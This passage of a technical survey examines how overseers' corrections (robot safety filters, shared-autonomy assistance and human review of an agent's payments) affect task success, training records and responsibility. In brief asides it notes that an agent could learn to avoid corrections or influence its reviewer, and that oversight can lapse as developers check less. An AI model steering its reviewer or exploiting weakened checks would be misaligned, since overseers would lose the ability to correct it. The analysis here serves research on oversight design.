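| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

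A developer who expects the filter to stay would choose a weight of 1, but a drone trained that way would hardly be able to fly the course if someone later removed the filter. A weight of 10 loses only 3.4 points while the filter is on and keeps the average return the same when it is off, although results without the filter then varied a great deal between runs. The best weight therefore depends on whether the filter will be kept in deployment, which the training program has no information about.

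Every policy stayed within the safety limits with the filter on and broke them with it off, even the policies that flew well without it and those with the largest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay even when a policy has learned to avoid corrections.

A policy trained without the filter, but with a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits, did almost as well as the best policy trained behind the filter. Its return was 210.3 once the filter was added, 2% lower. On a real drone, the returns were 311.7 for an unfiltered policy with a penalty and 316.1 for the best filtered one. The policies differed more during training. In simulation, the unfiltered ones broke the limits in at least 67% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the filtered ones, which could decide the choice for anyone training on a physical machine.

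### Training an agent to outgrow its filter

A filter may be worth removing because it is too slow for the robot's computer or needs measurements that the robot can't make outside the laboratory. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only in simulation and trains the policy to behave safely without it. The filter corrects each proposal, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with how unsafe the proposal was and how far the filter moved it.

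They tested the method on a point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy trained without one. Its training had seldom included the consequences of its bad proposals. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter, since adding the filter to training with the penalty raised the success rate by less than one point. The filter again mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

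The researchers also trained a humanoid robot this way. Without a filter, it walked around obstacles when its commands would have led it into them, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, where a robot trained without the method stumbled.

A penalty may not be enough in a crowd. Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of simulated robots to cross the same space while a central filter kept them apart. The filter had to know every robot's position and intended movement. With 20 robots, it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for a robot choosing its own action. The researchers wanted the robots to learn from the filter and then work without it.

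They identify two ways in which the filter interferes with this. First, action aliasing leads the critic to overvalue unsafe proposals. Second, the filter prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain almost none, and a robot that gets into one without the filter has never learned how to get out.

Their method has a remedy for each:

1. The critic and policy learn only from executed actions, so they never have to estimate the value of a proposal that the filter replaced.
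2. The training program invents situations in which robots are about to hit an obstacle, a wall or each other. It asks the filter what to do in each one and trains the policy to copy the answer.

The second step is called distillation because it transfers the filter's behaviour into the policy. It resembles DAgger, except that no robot has to enter the dangerous situation, so there are no collisions during training.

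### What each part of the method contributes

The researchers removed parts of the method in turn and ran the resulting policies without a filter. The table shows the share of test runs with a collision. The robots had trained in teams of three, and the last column shows results for a much larger group.

| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
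| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard algorithm and distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions made a large difference for three robots and none for sixteen, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which action is recorded, because the two algorithms also differ in other ways. An agent that credits the executed action plans as if no one will correct it. It may still be poorly prepared to work alone, because it can't learn from situations the overseer never let it reach.

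Distillation alone was safest in the large crowd, but 92.6% of robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method. Distillation teaches the policy to imitate a filtered, hand-designed controller and includes no reward for doing better than that controller.

In the main tests, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter. A version of CBF-RL collided in up to 44% of runs under the same conditions. Gadipudi and colleagues built that version on a different learning algorithm from the original, so the gap may make penalties look weaker than they are. The method also controlled teams of three and five small drones, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

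Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm an imperfect copy of the filter can do. The filter allows a robot to approach an obstacle only at a speed that falls as the gap closes. If the policy exceeds that speed by at most ν, the robot can enter its safety margin by at most

ν / α

where α sets how quickly the permitted speed falls. With α at 1 per second and an excess of 0.05 metres per second, the robot goes at most 5 centimetres into the margin. If the margin is 10 centimetres wide, there is no collision, however long the robot runs.

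This bound applies to robots that control their speed directly. The researchers relied on tests for robots with momentum, such as the drones. To turn the training error into a probability of collision, they also have to assume that the invented situations cover the ones the robots will meet. The results for larger teams suggest how that assumption fails, since collisions appeared in the hardest layout once there were more than 12 robots.

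### When the overseer is a person

A program can label thousands of imaginary near-collisions in a few minutes, which no person could do. But a company could ask an experienced reviewer to correct a few hundred invented invoices, including some with the wrong bank details. Accountants normally work from documents, so labelling invented cases should come more naturally to them than to drivers.

People also stop intervening more gradually than filters do. Baumann and colleagues found that, over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Developers in those sessions kept 65.0% of the agent's code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both wrote code. The agents may have done better work, or the developers may have checked less, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

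If developers check less, an agent could lose its overseer without anyone deciding to remove it. An agent that had learned to depend on a reviewer would then make mistakes that no one catches, and the lack of edits would look like success.

### What to record for the $9,000 invoice

For the payment that the overseer reduced to $6,000, the four approaches would put different things into the training record:

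| Approach | What the record would contain | When that would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | $9,000 and the result of paying $6,000, perhaps with a penalty | The company later lets such payments out unchecked |
| Credit the executed action | $6,000 and its result | The agent will work alone but has never seen what larger payments lead to |
| Copy the edit | The $6,000 call as the right answer | The overseer missed something |
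| Infer the reason | Both amounts and a likely reason | The reason is wrong, or depends on facts the agent can't see |

Copying the whole call is a mistake here because the edit was incomplete. Copying only the amount would still leave open whether the agent should pay the next supplier less.

Crediting the proposal is reasonable if the same check will apply to every payment. It is risky if the company plans to check only payments above $10,000 once the agent has a good record, because the next $9,000 proposal would then be paid in full. A penalty would discourage such proposals, which would be wrong if the overseer reduced the payment because of a one-off discount they had heard about by phone. Krasowski and colleagues found penalties useful in tasks where the filter's reasons were fixed and visible in the state, but this overseer's reasons are neither fixed nor visible there.

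Crediting the executed payment gives the most accurate account of what caused the loss. It also suits an agent that could influence its reviewer, because it removes the reward for avoiding corrections. If the agent will work alone, it also needs practice cases, for the same reason the robots needed invented near-collisions.

Inferring the reason for an edit could help the most with future invoices, but it is also the easiest to get wrong from one edit. The overseer could make the reason clear by adding a few words, such as "first instalment" or "discount agreed for March".

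A company can choose between these methods later if its log keeps the proposal, the executed payment, the result and any reason the overseer gave, because a developer can build any of the four records from them. If the software overwrites the $9,000 with the $6,000, no one can calculate a penalty, form a preference or see that there was a correction. Storing which fields the overseer checked would also help, because a later training program could then distinguish an account number that someone had approved from one that no one had looked at.

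## Whether the smallest change keeps the task intact

An edit can affect how an agent acts later, through the training record, but it also affects the current task, which has to continue from the changed action. Safety filters commonly change the proposed action as little as possible, but even a small change may take the task far from what the agent, or the person giving the commands, was trying to do.

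### The case for small edits

A proposed action usually reflects knowledge that the overseer lacks. A route planner has compared routes, and a pilot knows where they want to land. A filter that only checks for collisions has none of this information, so the less it changes the action, the less of that knowledge it discards. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) makes this argument for industry. A company whose controller works well wants to add safety guarantees without disturbing the rest of the system, so the proposed filter leaves the controller's actions unchanged in a region around normal operation.

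Small changes also preserve the feedback that people use to steer. HG-DAgger protects this feedback by letting a person take full control. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a person's input gets worse if the machine keeps ignoring it.

Written as a formula, projection is:

executed action = the safe action a that minimizes ‖a − proposed action‖²

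The bars stand for distance, such as the difference between two speeds or two steering angles. Nothing in the formula refers to the task.

### How a barrier function defines "safe"

Many filters define safety with a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. The function h gives every state a number, which is positive when the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a cart near a wall, h could be the gap between them. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

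rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. The cart may use up its gap, but more and more slowly as the gap shrinks. With k at 1 per second, it can approach the wall at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at only 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away. When the gap reaches zero, the permitted speed is zero too.

Suppose the cart is half a metre from the wall and its operator asks for 1 metre per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it. The nearest permitted action is 0.5 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it. The filter halves the dangerous part of the command and leaves the harmless part unchanged, which illustrates the appeal of projection.

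According to *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a system that starts in the safe set and runs behind such a filter stays there. This holds only if every state has an available action that satisfies the rule. A heavy cart with weak brakes may have no such action close to the wall, so engineers have to choose h to suit what the machine can do, which is often the hard part.

### Safe, and stuck

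If a pillar stands exactly between the cart and its goal, the cart's controller still proposes driving straight at the goal. As the cart nears the pillar, the filter cuts its forward speed further and further. The command has no sideways part to preserve, so the cart stops in front of the pillar and stays there, and the task fails even though each edit was the smallest one available.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that this is a general weakness. A controller that would reach its target from any starting point may fail to do so behind a filter. The filter can create new resting points, and some are stable, meaning the system drifts back to them after a small nudge. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered systems that go round in circles or move away without limit.

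Zhang and colleagues call minimal filters "myopic" because they minimize the change at the current step without accounting for how it may hinder the task later. They train their policy with the filter in place, so it can learn to steer around the pillar. Ames and colleagues instead put a measure of progress towards the goal into the same calculation as the safety rule. Both remedies need information about the goal, which the plain filter was designed to work without.

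### Averaging left and right

Blending keeps the result close to both the person's action and the robot's, yet it can send a robot into an obstacle that both were steering around. Equal weights aren't the only ones that do this. Suppose an obstacle stretches half a metre to each side of a robot's path. The person steers to pass 1 metre to the left of its centre (−1) and the robot's program steers to pass 1 metre to the right (+1). If α is the robot's share of control, the blended path passes at

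(1 − α) × (−1) + α × 1 = 2α − 1

| Robot's share, α | Where the path goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 m to the left | Clear |
| 0.3 | 0.4 m to the left | Collision |
| 0.5 | Through the centre | Collision |
| 0.7 | 0.4 m to the right | Collision |
| 0.9 | 0.8 m to the right | Clear |

Any share between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a crash, although either driver alone would have avoided one. In many systems α rises with the robot's confidence, so the danger is greatest when that confidence is moderate. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) warns that it can be very hard to predict when blending two safe inputs will cause a collision.

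Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the problem to what blending throws away. The robot's program could go left or right, and so could the person, but blending reduces each of them to a single choice before averaging. Trautman instead gives every possible pair of paths a score:

score = (how likely the person is to want their path) × (how good the robot's path is) × (how well the two paths agree)

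The robot then follows its own path from the highest-scoring pair. If the person clearly wants to go left, the best pair has both paths on the left, so the robot can use its second choice. Trautman proves that ordinary blending is the special case in which the person has exactly one path in mind and the robot's options form a single bell curve around one best path. With an obstacle in the way, the robot's options form two humps, and the average falls in the gap between them.

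*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a program that searches for situations in which assistance fails. The program found collisions under blending, even with a nearly perfect simulated user, when the two inputs pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. Blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which keeps the blend and puts a barrier-function filter after it. The filter should prevent the collision, but if the blended command still points straight at the obstacle, the robot may get stuck in front of it, like the cart.

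### One digit and a false statement

Distance is an even poorer guide when actions contain words and numbers. Changing the $9,000 payment to $6,000 altered one digit. But if the $6,000 was a first instalment, the agent's next step, marking the invoice as settled, became wrong because the company still owed at least $3,000.

Correcting the account number, which the overseer failed to do, would have saved the task and left the agent's purpose unchanged, since the agent meant to pay this supplier all along. That correction might have changed eight digits, making it eight times as large, by character count, as the edit that spoiled the task.

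A defender of small edits could reply that the overseer should still make the smallest change, but shouldn't measure changes to a payment in digits. The overseer should look for the permitted action whose consequences are closest to the intended ones. This is a good reply, but it gives up the main attraction of minimal edits, which was that the overseer didn't need to know what the action was for. It also gives the overseer more to edit. To keep the books accurate after an instalment, the overseer has to change both the payment and the step that follows it, and an overseer who reviews one tool call at a time may not have seen the second step yet.

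### Backing away from a battery

Three robot studies from the autumn of 2026 show how small edits affect a task. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object near both terminals at once can cause a short circuit, so the researchers counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both.

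Their filter predicted the next three steps and rejected any action that would bring the object too close. The researchers varied only the response to a rejection. The arm could hold still, retreat from the terminals, or make the nearest permitted movement, which the program found by projection with a barrier rule. In a fourth option, sampled search, the program tried a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those most like the original command. The researchers tested each option from the same 192 starting situations.

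| Response to a rejected action | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Steps on which the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | None |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Nearest permitted movement | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Retreating changed the robot's proposed action the most and was the safest response. It also kept nearly all the task success, probably because the arm could approach again by a slightly different path. The two small-edit methods completed a few more tasks than retreating, but only their increase in hazard was statistically significant. Holding still reduced task success the most. When the arm doesn't move, the robot tends to propose the same action again, which would explain why the filter had to step in ten times as often.

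Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining hazard to how close small edits leave the arm to the forbidden region, since this danger depends on proximity. The nearest permitted movement keeps as much of the original motion as possible, so the object travels along the region's edge. With a second robot policy, neither small-edit method changed task success or hazard at all compared with no filter.

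The comparison puts projection at a slight disadvantage. For the results in the table, the filter's boundary and the danger line were both 20 millimetres, so a movement that stopped at the boundary had no safety margin. The researchers tried wider and narrower margins only with retreat. Projection with a wider margin might have done better, though it would also have interfered more often. Their projection was also approximate, and in 9% of interventions it found no acceptable correction and defaulted to holding still.

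### A needle that missed its target

The smallest edit can also be small by a measure unrelated to the task. In October, Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere tested a handheld robot that moves a needle relative to its handle (*Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation*, 2026). Four beginners looked through a microscope and held the tip at a target for five and a half minutes. Outside their view, the needle passed through a small hole that represented the opening in a patient's eye. Touching the edge of the hole counted as a safety violation.

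| Condition | Time touching the edge | Average distance of the tip from the target |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 38.7% | 363 µm |
| Tremor reduction | 72.0% | 473 µm |
| Safety rule only | 0.2% | 1,112 µm |
| Safety rule and guidance | 0.3% | 380 µm |

With only the safety rule, the robot almost eliminated contact and tripled the error. The program kept the needle clear of the edge with as little motor movement as it could, and the cheapest way to do that happened to swing the tip away from the target. For the last condition, the researchers changed what the program minimized:

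motor movement + w × (distance of the tip from the target)²

where w sets the weight on accuracy. The safety rule stayed as strict as before. It limits only two of the needle's six ways of moving, so the robot could use the others to keep the tip in place. This is the ruler argument in practice, since the edit became useful once its size included distance from the goal.

The motors can move only a short way, so the robot couldn't always provide full guidance and safety together. When the motors had little range left, the program gradually reduced the guidance, partly so that the person would notice and move their hand. The tip was off by an average of 64 micrometres with full guidance and 486 with reduced guidance, which was in force 79% of the time. The safety rule on its own increased the error for all four participants, but they were novices doing an artificial task, so the results can't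 show how surgeons would do.

### Sixty-one seconds in front of a switch

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) put a projection filter between a humanoid robot and a person controlling it with a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two switches on a wall with a tool fixed to its wrist. The filter kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from the other switch and from the walls. It passed safe commands unchanged and replaced unsafe ones with the nearest command that met its limits.

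The operator deliberately moved towards the wrong switch in all 12 attempts, but the tool never operated it. The tool operated the right switch in ten attempts. The other two failed when the operator changed targets without moving the robot, and the operator attributed both failures to the tool's reach.

The filter froze the arm 158 times when it had no acceptable command ready. In 148 cases the hold lasted no more than two control cycles, or roughly four hundredths of a second. One hold lasted 61.38 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the other switch, where the program could not work out its safety limits. The program therefore held the arm still, which kept the tool in the position that had caused the problem. It had no time limit for holds and no way to recover automatically, so the hold ended only when the operator ordered the arm back to its starting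 position.

Liu and colleagues had planned for a related problem. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch at the 5-centimetre limit, the smallest edit would have held the tool there for as long as they pushed. The designers gave up minimal edits at this point, where the conflict was sharpest, and had the system move the arm all the way back and wait for the operator to start again. This happened in 11 of the 12 attempts.

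In a separate simulation, the robot pressed a button with its finger. Without a filter, it pressed the button and withdrew without forbidden contact in five of nine runs. With the full filter, which also limited the finger's direction at each stage of the press, it succeeded in all nine. With the filter but without its direction limits, the robot failed to press the button at all in three runs. In another test, the researchers rotated the panel by 5 degrees but left the filter's map unchanged. The robot went through every stage of the task and made no forbidden contact, but it never pressed the button, a failure that would not appear in a log of safety violations alone.

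### Working out the goal before helping

Researchers on shared autonomy instead try to find out what the person wants and then choose an action that serves it. In an influential 2013 version, Dragan and Srinivasa had the robot predict the person's goal and blend in more help as its confidence grew. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). They point out that in a cluttered scene, the robot may not be sure of the goal until the person has nearly reached it, so the help arrives when it is least useful.

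Javdani and colleagues instead keep a probability for every possible goal:

probability of a goal ∝ (probability of the person's inputs if that were the goal) × (its earlier probability)

The calculation uses only the person's inputs. If it also counted the robot's own movements, the robot would drift towards its best guess, treat that drift as evidence and become more certain for no good reason. For each possible action, the robot then works out

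expected cost = the sum over goals of (probability of the goal) × (cost of finishing from there)

and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a robot arm holds a fork above two pieces of food, and the person is equally likely to want either. Turning the fork to point down would leave 10 seconds of work for either piece. Moving left would leave 9 seconds if the person wants the left piece and 15 if they want the right one, an average of 12. So the robot turns the fork. If the person then pushes the joystick left and the probability of the left piece rises to 0.9, moving left costs 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 15 = 9.6 seconds on average, and the robot moves left.

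The method assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step, which makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second. Because of this assumption, the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable because people keep steering and would be annoyed if the robot tested them.

In the search for failures described above, this method avoided the left-or-right collisions. The person's input changes the robot's estimate of the goal but isn't averaged into the movement. Inferring a goal from a short list is also simpler than learning a person's objective from how they push a robot.

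### People who disliked better help

Javdani and colleagues tested their method on people twice. In the first study, ten people with some robotics experience used joysticks to make an arm pick up a cup, a block or a canteen. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less with Javdani's method than with predict-then-act blending, and they knew they were faster. But they felt significantly less in control. On average, they rated their willingness to use blending at 4.90 out of 7, against 4.10 for Javdani's method, although that difference was not statistically significant. One person got quicker with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

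The recordings suggest why people's preferences differed. Some people who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was reaching for the object they wanted but overriding the path they wanted to take.

The second study used a harder task. The researchers analysed data from 22 people, who had to line up a fork with a piece of food using a joystick that moved the arm in only two directions at a time. The study compared four levels of help: none, blending, the new method, and full autonomy, in which the robot itself picked a piece of food. The new method led to more successful attempts than no help or blending, and people ranked it above blending. Blending gave no help 69% of the time because its estimate of the goal was too uncertain, and it did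 not help with turning the fork at the start, which was slow.

Full autonomy was the fastest and needed no steering, but people tended to prefer doing everything themselves, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Many complained that they couldn't choose what to eat, and one said that autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The robot improved on the person's actions in time and effort, but it also replaced the task of getting the marshmallow with that of getting some food.

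The new method had a smaller version of this fault. If the camera got the food's position slightly wrong, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect this and help less.

### The nearest of the good actions

Reddy and colleagues keep the idea of a small edit but change the set of actions it can choose from. Instead of picking the nearest *safe* action, their program first estimates how well each action would serve the task. It discards those that fall too far below the best one and then takes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's:

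executed action = the action closest to the person's, among those with Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, best action) − margin

Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle and the margin is 2:

| Action | Hard left | Slight left | Straight on | Slight right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 7 | 9 | −50 | 10 | 7 |

The program lets slight left and slight right through unchanged. If the person steers hard left, the program softens it to slight left, even though slight right has the highest value. The person keeps their choice of side, and the robot never drives straight on. The margin sets how far a command's value can fall below the highest value before the program changes the command. A margin of 3 would let hard left through unchanged, while a margin of 0 would force every command to slight right.

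It is hard to find values that reflect what this particular person wants. In the main version, the program starts with no list of goals. It treats the person's input as one more sensor reading and learns from two kinds of reward. Some rewards are for generally sensible behavior, such as not crashing, and a final one depends on whether the person succeeded. In a landing game, for example, the pilot may know where to land when the program hasn't been given the site. Over many attempts, the program can learn how steering relates to success and, in effect, infer the landing site from how the pilot moves the stick.

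Twelve people tested this in the game, and four more flew a real quadrotor. Reddy and colleagues report that the human pilots succeeded substantially more often with help and had fewer catastrophic failures. They describe the work as a proof of concept. The method also needs a person to say whether each attempt succeeded and a task that people can repeat many times, so it suits landing a drone much better than paying a supplier once.

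In the *AvE* (2020) version of this design, the program also favours situations in which the person's commands have more effect on what happens next, such as when a spacecraft is level rather than tumbling. This protects the person's ability to pursue their goal even if the program has guessed the wrong one.

### Editing the beginning and letting the model finish

All of these methods produce a finished action. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, June 2026) moves the edit to an earlier stage. Some robots run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of movement tokens, much as a language model produces words. Each token depends on the ones before it. In the model Chan and Kao used, the first tokens set the broad direction of a short movement and later ones add fine detail.

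Their method works as follows:

1. The person presses a key for one of six directions.
2. The program converts that direction into the tokens for a steady movement that way.
3. It puts the first few of those tokens at the start of the model's sequence.
4. The model writes the remaining tokens itself, taking into account the new beginning, the images and the instruction.

To test how much to edit a robot's actions, the researchers placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to put "the block" in the bowl, without specifying which one. They then steered the robot towards one of the blocks.

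| Tokens fixed by the person | Robot took the intended block | Directness of the path (1 is a straight line) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Fixing one token was not enough to convey what the person wanted. Fixing more than two gave no more control and made the movement clumsier, because the model had less left to refine. When the researchers fixed two later tokens instead of the first two, the robot still put a block in the bowl, but it was more often the wrong block because the edit missed the part of the action that held the goal.

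Seven people then used the method on two household jobs. Success at putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10.0% to 72.5%. When the job was swapping two sponges between plates, the share of the three moves completed rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. This model has no memory of its past actions, so the people kept track of the plan while the model handled the grasping. Chan and Kao compared steering with only the robot working alone, so the figures don't show whether people would have done as well by driving the arm themselves.

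Software agents that run on language models also write their actions token by token, so an overseer could try the same thing with a payment by fixing the amount at $6,000 and having the agent rewrite the rest of the call and the steps that follow. The agent could then notice that $6,000 doesn't match a $9,000 invoice. But it wouldn't know why the amount had changed unless someone told it, and it might still mark the invoice as settled.

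### Measuring this for software agents

Researchers who work with robots know what the task was, so they can measure whether an edit kept it intact. Zhang and colleagues report the share of its unfiltered reward that a robot still earns with the filter on. Chan and Kao count how often the robot took the block the person meant. Researchers could adapt both measures for software agents.

The first measure would be task success retained, which is the completion rate with the overseer divided by the completion rate without it, on the same set of tasks. This works for edits that should leave the goal unchanged, such as fixing a file path. It doesn't work when the overseer means to change the goal, because an agent that ignored the change and finished its original task would score well. In those cases, the tester needs to write down what the overseer wants before the run and check the final result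 against it.

The $6,000 payment would make a useful pair of tests. In one, the supplier has agreed to a discount, so the invoice should be settled. In the other, the payment is an instalment, so the accounts should show $3,000 still owing. The edit is identical in both, so an agent that always marks the invoice as settled would pass only the first. An agent that looks for the supplier's message about a discount, or asks, could pass both. Testers could also count the statements in the steps after each edit that the edit had made false.

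Cao and colleagues' design, which kept the situation and the rejected action rule the same and varied only the response, would make the comparison fair. A test for software agents could stop a run just before a faulty tool call and continue it from there with each of four responses: a one-field edit, a full rewrite of the call, a block, and a note sent back to the agent. If the testers also recorded how many characters each edit changed, they could check directly whether smaller edits keep more of the task.

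Completion rates would still not show what the people with the joysticks objected to. Javdani and colleagues asked participants separately whether they felt in control and whether the robot did what they wanted. In the first study, people felt clearly less in control with the more helpful system, but their answers about whether the robot did what they wanted differed much less between systems. Someone whose emails or payments pass through an automatic editor could answer the same two questions.

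## Who is responsible for a corrected action

When a corrected payment goes wrong, "Who is responsible?" can mean three things. Causal responsibility depends on whose choices made a difference to the outcome. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, so it also depends on what people knew, what they intended and what else they could have done. Legal responsibility is about who has to pay compensation or face punishment under a particular country's laws.

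Legal responsibility for an action doesn't always fall on whoever controlled it. Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations still make the pilots legally responsible for the flight, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Legal standards also vary with what is at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some kinds of liability for damage require only fairly simple causal control over an event, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

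An AI agent can't pay damages or serve a sentence, so the dispute is over which people or companies answer for a corrected action. Three versions of the payments example separate the main views:

- The edit causes the harm. The agent proposes a correct payment, but the overseer replaces the account number with an out-of-date one and the money goes to a stranger.
- The edit reduces the harm without preventing it. The company owes $5,000 and the agent proposes $9,000. The overseer cuts this to $6,000, so the company overpays by $1,000 instead of $4,000.
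- The fault is in a part the overseer left alone. This is the original invoice, where the overseer changed $9,000 to $6,000 and the money went to the wrong account number that the agent had entered.

### Holding the overseer responsible

The overseer was the only person who saw the payment, could have stopped it and chose its final form. The agent's developer, for example, may never have heard of the supplier.

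Common-law courts have a related idea called the intervening act. If one person creates a danger and another then makes a free and informed choice that produces the harm, the later choice can break the chain of causation and free the first person from liability. A later act that the first person should have foreseen usually doesn't break the chain.

This view fits the overseer who typed in the out-of-date account number, because the agent's proposal was harmless until then. It fits the original invoice case less well, because the wrong number was already there, and failing to catch someone else's mistake doesn't usually excuse the person who made it. A developer that sells a payments agent with a review step can also foresee that reviewers will miss things. A defender of this view could reply that the overseer also released the payment, and that no money would have moved otherwise.

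Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, offers a moral basis for holding the overseer responsible, but only if two conditions are met. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. An experienced accountant who knows that the agent sometimes gets account numbers wrong and that releasing payments is their job could meet the tracing condition.

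Being present isn't enough, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a more important part, or may have too little information to act usefully. An overseer whose screen shows a payment's full amount but hides most of the account number controls the amount but has little control over where the money goes.

Responsibility can also begin before the review. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this reasoning to pilots, who can override an aircraft's collision avoidance system. A pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do their duty, and may be to blame if they skip the check and then can't act. Similarly, an overseer who knows that the screen hides account numbers, and keeps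 releasing payments without telling anyone, can't put all the blame on the screen. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible if they failed in their work.

Holding the overseer responsible for the whole result works worst when the edit reduced the harm. The overseer who cut the overpayment saved the company $3,000. If choosing the final form of an action made someone responsible for all of it, this overseer would be worse off than a colleague who approved the $9,000 without reading it, and reviewers would have good reason never to edit anything.

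### Measuring each contribution

Another approach is to ask how much each choice contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with the usual test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when causes overlap. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so no voter would count as a cause of the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have to change before a given factor became decisive:

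degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the cause in question. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

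For the original invoice, suppose the company owed the full $9,000. The degrees depend on which harm is in question:

| Harm | Agent enters the wrong account number | Overseer leaves the number alone | Overseer cuts $9,000 to $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money went to the wrong account | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The supplier received less than $9,000 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either the agent or the overseer could have kept the money out of the wrong account by getting the account number right, whatever the amount. The supplier's shortfall has two overlapping causes, the wrong account number and the reduced amount. Correcting only the account number would still have left the supplier $3,000 short, and restoring only the full amount would still have left it with nothing. Each cause becomes decisive only after one other change, so k is 1.

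These degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a second reviewer had also missed the account number, and either reviewer could have corrected it alone, both would have a degree of 1. Each reviewer's degree would fall to 1/2 only if both had needed to object to stop the payment. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's responsibility.

When the overseer replaces the agent's correct number with an out-of-date one, the edit gets 1 and the agent's number gets 0. The overpayment case shows a weakness in the measure, which depends on whether the harm happened and not on its size. If the overseer would have accepted a correct proposal, the agent's $9,000 and the overseer's $6,000 both get 1 for the overpayment, and the overseer gets no credit for removing three-quarters of the error.

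The result also depends on how someone describes the events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since normality affects what people call a cause. If companies normally phone a supplier to confirm its bank details, skipping the call would stand out as a cause of the loss.

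### From responsibility to blame

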